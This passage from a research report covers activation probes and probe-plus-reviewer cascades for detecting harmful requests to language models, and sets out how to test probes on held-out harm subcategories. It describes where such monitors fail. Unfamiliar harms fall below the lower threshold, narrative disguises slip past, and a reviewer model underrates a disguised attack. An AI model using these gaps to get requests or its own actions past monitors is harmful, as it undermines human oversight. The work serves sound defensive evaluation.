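The gain is largest for denial of service, which the probe ranks fairly well but scores too low for a strict threshold. For a harm with no component along the probe's direction, the probe passes on only 10% of requests, by chance, so even a perfect reviewer would miss the other 90%. The calculation also likely overstates the reviewer's accuracy, because harmless requests that the probe flags are probably harder than average to judge.

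Kramár and colleagues' cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. A prompt below the lower one passes, a prompt above the upper one counts as an attack, and Gemini reviews only the prompts in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Combining the two monitors can help because they have different weaknesses. The rolling attention probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but twice as many narrative disguises.

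The lower threshold is the risky one for new harms because developers set it using known attacks, and an unfamiliar request that scores below it never reaches the reviewer. Describing the new harm to the reviewer therefore doesn't help catch requests that the probe has already let through.

Reviewers can also overrule a correct alarm. In one of Reflection AI's test conversations, the user described destroying a company's billing records as a routine clean-up. Iris flagged both the request and the model's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3 scored them 55 and 50 out of 100 for harmfulness, below its thresholds of 63 and 73. If Kimi had been reviewing Iris's alarms, it would have let the attack continue.

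An upper threshold like Google DeepMind's avoids this when the probe is very confident, because the reviewer never sees those cases. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead combined the scores of linear probes and separate classifiers, and the combination performed better. Combining scores lets a strong signal from one monitor make up for a weak one from the other, but it requires running the separate classifier on every conversation whose scores are combined.

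OpenAI uses a longer chain to look for misbehaviour by its own models in internal use, which is a different problem from misuse by customers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic. In any cascade, auditing a random sample of the conversations that the probe did not flag can find harms that would otherwise never reach the reviewer. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, though, so a small sample could easily contain none of the new kind.

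## How to design an evaluation that holds out a branch of a taxonomy

The literature still lacks an experiment that holds out one subcategory of harm while training on the others in the same category. This would need little computation, since each round of retraining a logistic-regression probe took only minutes in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Keeping the held-out subcategory from influencing any decision that shapes the probe is harder, as is collecting enough prompts to measure the result.

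Below, a branch means any category and everything under it, whether a single subcategory or a whole parent category. A fold is one round of training and testing with one branch held out.

### The procedure

1. Fix the taxonomy, the test prompts and the main measure before training any probe. A researcher who draws the boundaries after seeing the scores can merge a subcategory the probe misses into a sibling it catches. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, set four useful rules for the taxonomy they used to test a safety classifier: siblings don't overlap, categories differ by type of harm and not by severity, names describe concrete actions, and every category has at least one sibling.

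2. Label each harmful prompt with every branch it fits, and remove all prompts that fit the held-out branch, whatever their main label. Catch-all categories need particular care. By the count in *HoloAegis* (2026), BeaverTails has about 60,000 items under non-violent unethical behaviour, and some of them could belong to almost any branch.

3. Remove near-duplicates. A simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "Take rival website offline" and "take rival server offline" share three of five words, so they score 0.6. Islam and Surdeanu compared two public datasets this way, ignoring common words, and 10.2% of the test prompts in one scored at least 0.9 against some training prompt in the other. Word overlap misses paraphrases, so a second check should compare text embeddings, which are vectors that represent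 meaning.

4. Choose the layer, the pooling method and the training settings without the held-out branch. The choice matters a great deal. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, accuracy on BIPIA's hidden instructions was 7.4% at layer 19 and 63.1% at layer 31. *The Entanglement Wall* warns that its own follow-up test may be optimistic because the researcher picked probes whose ranking on the test pairs was already known. A safe alternative is an inner round of the same test. With denial of service set aside, train on phishing and malware, test on credential theft, rotate through the three, and keep the layer with the best average.

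5. Write matched benign examples for the held-out branch and use them only for testing. Remove harmless prompts on the same topic from training as well, because they could teach the probe that the topic is safe, as may have happened with copyright. Real traffic does contain such prompts, so a second run that keeps them is also worth reporting.

6. Set the threshold on harmless validation prompts, for instance to flag 1% of them, and then freeze it. The best threshold for each held-out dataset in *When Benchmarks Lie* ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so resetting it can change the result completely. As David and colleagues point out, tuning the threshold on each new dataset tests the probe and the tuning together.

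7. Repeat for every branch. Report recall for each one, the worst as well as the mean, and the share of matched benign prompts that the probe flags at the frozen threshold. Kang and colleagues found that the F1 scores of text classifiers generally had a standard deviation of more than ten points across categories, so a mean alone can hide a serious gap.

### The folds for the cyberattacks probe

For the running example, suppose the developer has labelled data for all four subcategories, including denial of service. The first four rows each leave out one subcategory. The fifth row leaves out the whole parent category, and the sixth leaves out a single combination of attack and target.

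| Left out | Harmful training data | Overlapping prompts to remove | Matched benign test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Phishing, malware, credential theft | Malware that makes other people's computers flood a site | Load-testing one's own server |
| Phishing | Malware, credential theft, denial of service | Fake login pages filed under credential theft | Teaching staff to spot fake emails |
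| Malware | Phishing, credential theft, denial of service | Emails with infected attachments, programs that record passwords | Analysing a virus in an isolated lab |
| Credential theft | Phishing, malware, denial of service | Emails that ask for passwords, programs that record them | Checking the strength of one's own passwords |
| All cyberattacks | Weapons, drugs, violence and other parents | Phishing filed under fraud, data theft filed under privacy | All four sets above |
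| Denial of service against hospitals | Denial of service against other targets, other attacks on hospitals | Requests to flood a clinic's booking site | Load-testing a hospital's own booking site |

Removing the overlapping prompts can shrink a fold's training data a lot. Many phishing emails are meant to steal passwords, so the credential-theft fold also loses much of its phishing data. The remaining phishing prompts might be fake invoices and requests for money. Each fold should use the same number of harmful training prompts, because otherwise a probe could score badly on one fold merely because it had less training data.

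### A subcategory, a parent or a combination

Leaving denial of service out of training tests whether what the probe learned from other cyberattacks applies to a new one. Leaving out all cyberattacks tests whether the probe detects harm in general. A probe with high recall in the first test and low recall in the second has learned something specific to cyberattacks, which could be their intent or just their technical vocabulary. The matched benign prompts help distinguish between the two.

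In the combination fold, the training data include the attack (flooding a system) and the target (a hospital), but never together. A researcher can arrange three kinds of attack and three kinds of target in a grid, train the probe on eight of the nine cells and test it on the ninth. This should be the easiest of the three tests, unless the harm direction changes when the two are combined, as the interaction term in the theory allows.

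These folds all change the content of a request. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, separate content from four other ways in which an input can be new to a safety classifier:

| Level | What is new | Example for the cyberattacks probe |
|---|---|---|
| Family | The broad type of input | Training on prompts, testing on records of an agent using tools |
| Schema | The layout within a familiar type | Tool records in another program's format |
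| Policy | The rule that the classifier must apply | A company that forbids load tests without written approval |
| Composition | A combination of familiar features | A familiar policy applied to a record of several agents |
| Content | The subject, tool or kind of violation | Denial of service |

Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases, wrote each in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions, and trained a small text classifier to judge all versions of a case alike. Its F1 score on an outside set of agent records rose from 9.8 to 66.4. That benchmark had a new schema, and two others tested new policies. Pham and colleagues make no claim about entirely new safety domains, so their results are not evidence that a monitor would detect an unseen subcategory.

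A change of format can also alter how many cases clear a confidence threshold. Pham and colleagues set a threshold at which the classifier would decide at least 80% of development cases and pass on the rest. On the three new benchmarks, it decided 73% to 78% of cases when trained to calibrate its confidence, but only 34% to 42% without that training.

A branch test should therefore keep the format fixed. The researcher can then test familiar attacks and denial of service, each in both the familiar format and a new one. A probe that fails only on denial of service in the new format has a problem that testing either change alone would not reveal.

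### Comparisons that make a score interpretable

A recall of 35% on denial of service could be due to the lack of relevant training examples, or the requests could be hard for any probe. Comparison with a second probe that did train on denial of service can distinguish the two explanations, because the second probe's recall serves as a ceiling. For example, when Islam and Surdeanu removed fraud from their text classifier's training data, only the comparison with full training showed that the removal had reduced performance by almost nothing.

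The ceiling probe must be trained on the same total number of harmful examples and tested on the same prompts, and its denial-of-service training examples must come from different scenarios than those in the test set. A developer who might deploy a separate probe for each subcategory should also use one to compute a second ceiling. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes built for a single type of deception beat a general probe on 12 of the 16 types studied.

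Four other comparisons help to explain where the recall comes from:

- A probe for an unrelated parent, such as weapons. If it catches as many denial-of-service requests as the cyberattacks probe, the other cyberattacks contributed nothing specific.
- A classifier that uses only word counts, trained and tested on the same folds. On the matched prompt pairs that Bosco and Srinivasan built from templates, a probe limited to surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 and their harm probe reached 0.99. A good test set should produce a similar contrast.
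- The same probe on an untrained copy of the model. Since directions from random weights have already separated some harmful and harmless datasets well, any recall that the untrained copy matches needs no learned understanding of harm.
- A language model that reads the text and a written policy describing denial of service. If it succeeds where the probe fails, the text contains enough information to detect the requests.

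The last comparison depends on the prompt's wording. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, four versions of a prompt for the same model detected between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of harmless inputs. The researcher should therefore choose the wording using branches other than the held-out one, and compare monitors at similar false-positive rates.

A written policy does not guarantee detection either. After training on public datasets, a version of Shieldstral caught 46% of violations in a taxonomy whose labels it had never seen. Training on generated examples with finer distinctions raised recall to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. (That test asked whether a text contained one particular harm, so many of its negative examples were harmful in some other way. A probe with a single harm score needs harmless ones.)

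With invented results for the running example, and every threshold set to flag 1% of the same harmless validation prompts, the recalls might look like this:

| Branch left out | Probe without the branch | Ceiling | Weapons probe | Word counts | Untrained model | Text classifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 71% | 88% | 23% | 30% | 12% | 85% |
| Malware | 78% | 91% | 25% | 41% | 10% | 88% |
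| Credential theft | 80% | 90% | 24% | 52% | 14% | 86% |
| Denial of service | 35% | 84% | 20% | 9% | 8% | 81% |
| Mean | 66% | 88% | 23% | 33% | 11% | 85% |

Reporting only the mean of 66% would hide the failure on denial of service, where recall is 35%. The ceiling probe catches 84% of those requests, so they are detectable, and leaving the branch out of training lowered recall by 49 points. The weapons probe catches 20% of them, so training on the other cyberattacks added only about 15 points. Credential theft has the highest recall, but word counts alone reach 52%, so some of that recall may come from vocabulary it shares with phishing.

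### How many new examples close the gap

The researcher can then add a few denial-of-service examples to the training data, measure recall on the same test set, and repeat with more examples until recall reaches the ceiling. The resulting curve shows how much data a developer would need after discovering a new kind of attack. The worked model suggests its shape. Let each of the three familiar subcategories have 100 examples, all with equal weight:

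| Denial-of-service examples added | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 30 | 32% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 100 | 69% |

Closing half the gap takes nearly 50 examples here, because ten examples make up only 3% of the harmful data and barely move its average. Giving each example more weight would narrow the gap with fewer examples, but the probe would then depend heavily on the quirks of ten prompts.

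The curve also depends on how the developer uses scarce examples. With one to ten spam emails, Tyagi and Heimersheim raised recall at 1% false positives by about 9 points on average by training on 1,750 harmless emails instead of an equally small number. Doubling the spam set with variants written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real examples. Probes trained on sets expanded 10 or 20 times did worse than those trained on moderately expanded sets, probably because they began to fit the language model's style. Small samples vary a lot, so each point on the curve should average many random draws. Tyagi and Heimersheim used ten for most of their probes.

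### How many test prompts

If a probe catches eight of CatQA's ten questions on a subcategory, the measured recall is 80%, but the true recall could be much lower. For a measured recall p on n independent prompts, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
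| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% |

Ten prompts are too few to distinguish an excellent probe from one that misses half of all attacks. A hundred prompts give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is enough to detect a large gap such as the one in the invented results. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 prompts.

Estimating recall on the worst branch takes more prompts than estimating mean recall, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If the probe's true recall is 80% on all four branches, the lowest measured score will average about 67% with 10 prompts per branch and 76% with 100.

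Estimating false-positive rates requires even larger samples. If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²). One text classifier that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.12%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, an evaluation would need about 3,840 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

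### Resampling related prompts together

The Wilson interval assumes that the prompts are independent, and safety datasets often break that assumption. A researcher might write ten denial-of-service scenarios and have a language model phrase each in ten ways. If the probe catches one phrasing, it will probably catch the others. With m prompts per scenario and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, n prompts are worth about

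n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, the 100 prompts are worth 18, and the margin grows from 8 points to about 18.

A grouped bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without a value for ρ. The researcher draws ten scenarios at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher computes recall on all the prompts from the drawn scenarios, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the probe caught 80 of 100 prompts by catching every version of eight scenarios and none of the other two, the interval runs from 50% to 100%.

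Alfano and colleagues resampled this way, keeping related conversations together. For the recorded attacks on their model, they drew whole harmful behaviours rather than single attempts. To compare a held-out probe with its ceiling, the researcher should apply each draw to both probes and compute an interval for the difference. This removes the variation caused by scenarios that are hard for both.

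The bootstrap can't estimate uncertainty when every group has the same outcome. If the probe catches all ten scenarios, every draw gives 100% and the interval has no width. A Wilson interval that counts scenarios rather than prompts has a lower limit of 72% for ten out of ten.

The evaluation should use the same groups to split the data into training, validation and test sets. Pham and colleagues built their development set from 100 of their 1,000 underlying cases. If they had divided the individual texts at random instead, versions of the same case could have ended up both in the development set and outside it.

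### Are the branches arbitrary?

One objection is that a held-out branch is only as meaningful as the taxonomy it comes from, and taxonomies differ. *HoloAegis* places child abuse under sexual content, while the taxonomy that Calvi and colleagues used for testing places it under health. Their training taxonomy has a single crime class that includes drugs, fraud and hacking, while their test taxonomy splits crime into three classes, one of them cybercrime. Hacking is therefore a subcategory in the first and close to a whole parent class in the second. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on another text-based classifier, states that its taxonomy encodes one deployment policy and is not a claim about harm in general.

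The objection is valid for broad conclusions. A result from one taxonomy can't establish that a probe detects "unseen harms", because another taxonomy would define different ones. The objection is weaker against the narrower finding that a probe trained without denial-of-service requests detected 35% of them, because that result doesn't depend on what the branch is called.

The ceiling comparison also shows whether the boundary between a branch and its siblings affects the probe's recall. If a branch were an arbitrary collection of prompts, removing it would lower recall no more than removing the same number of prompts at random, and recall would stay near the ceiling. A large gap is evidence that the branch contains something its siblings lack.

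Researchers can test how far a conclusion depends on the taxonomy by labelling the same prompts under a second one that other people designed. Calvi and colleagues' two taxonomies would suit this test, since they have 73 and 52 narrowest categories and none match one to one. If the probe misses the same prompts whenever their branch is held out, under either taxonomy, the labels are unlikely to have caused the weakness.

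### Has the model already seen every category?

A second objection is that no branch is really unseen. The language model's pretraining data already covered denial-of-service attacks, so leaving them out of the probe's few thousand training examples hides very little.

"Unseen" here means absent from the probe's labelled examples. A probe can detect a new subcategory only if the model already represents it, and the test measures whether the direction learned from other harms picks up that representation. Knowledge in the model doesn't guarantee that it will. The base model behind Shieldstral was pretrained on a great deal of text, yet without safety training it flagged none of the violations in Calvi and colleagues' test. This shows that pretraining alone does not produce a working monitor. The model may have answered "no" to everything, however, so the result doesn't show what its activations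 contained.

Tyagi and Heimersheim controlled for the model's own ability to identify spam by having it classify each email and keeping only the emails it classified correctly. A test on denial of service could divide requests the same way. If the model classifies a request as harmful but the probe misses it, the probe is at fault. If both miss it, the activations may not contain the information needed to detect the harm. The main result should still include both groups, since a deployed monitor would be used on both. Tyagi and Heimersheim's filter also kept emails that the model classified correctly but with little confidence, so a stricter cut-off would separate the groups better.

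Safety training is a more serious problem than pretraining. The developer of a chat model has probably trained it to refuse requests for denial-of-service attacks, so its activations may reflect labels the researcher thought were absent. Running the same folds on the base model would show how much the probe relies on safety training.

Neither version can replace a test on attacks that nobody had described when the model's training ended. That test requires techniques published after the end of the training data. There may be only a few such techniques, and all the prompts a researcher writes about one technique count as a single group.
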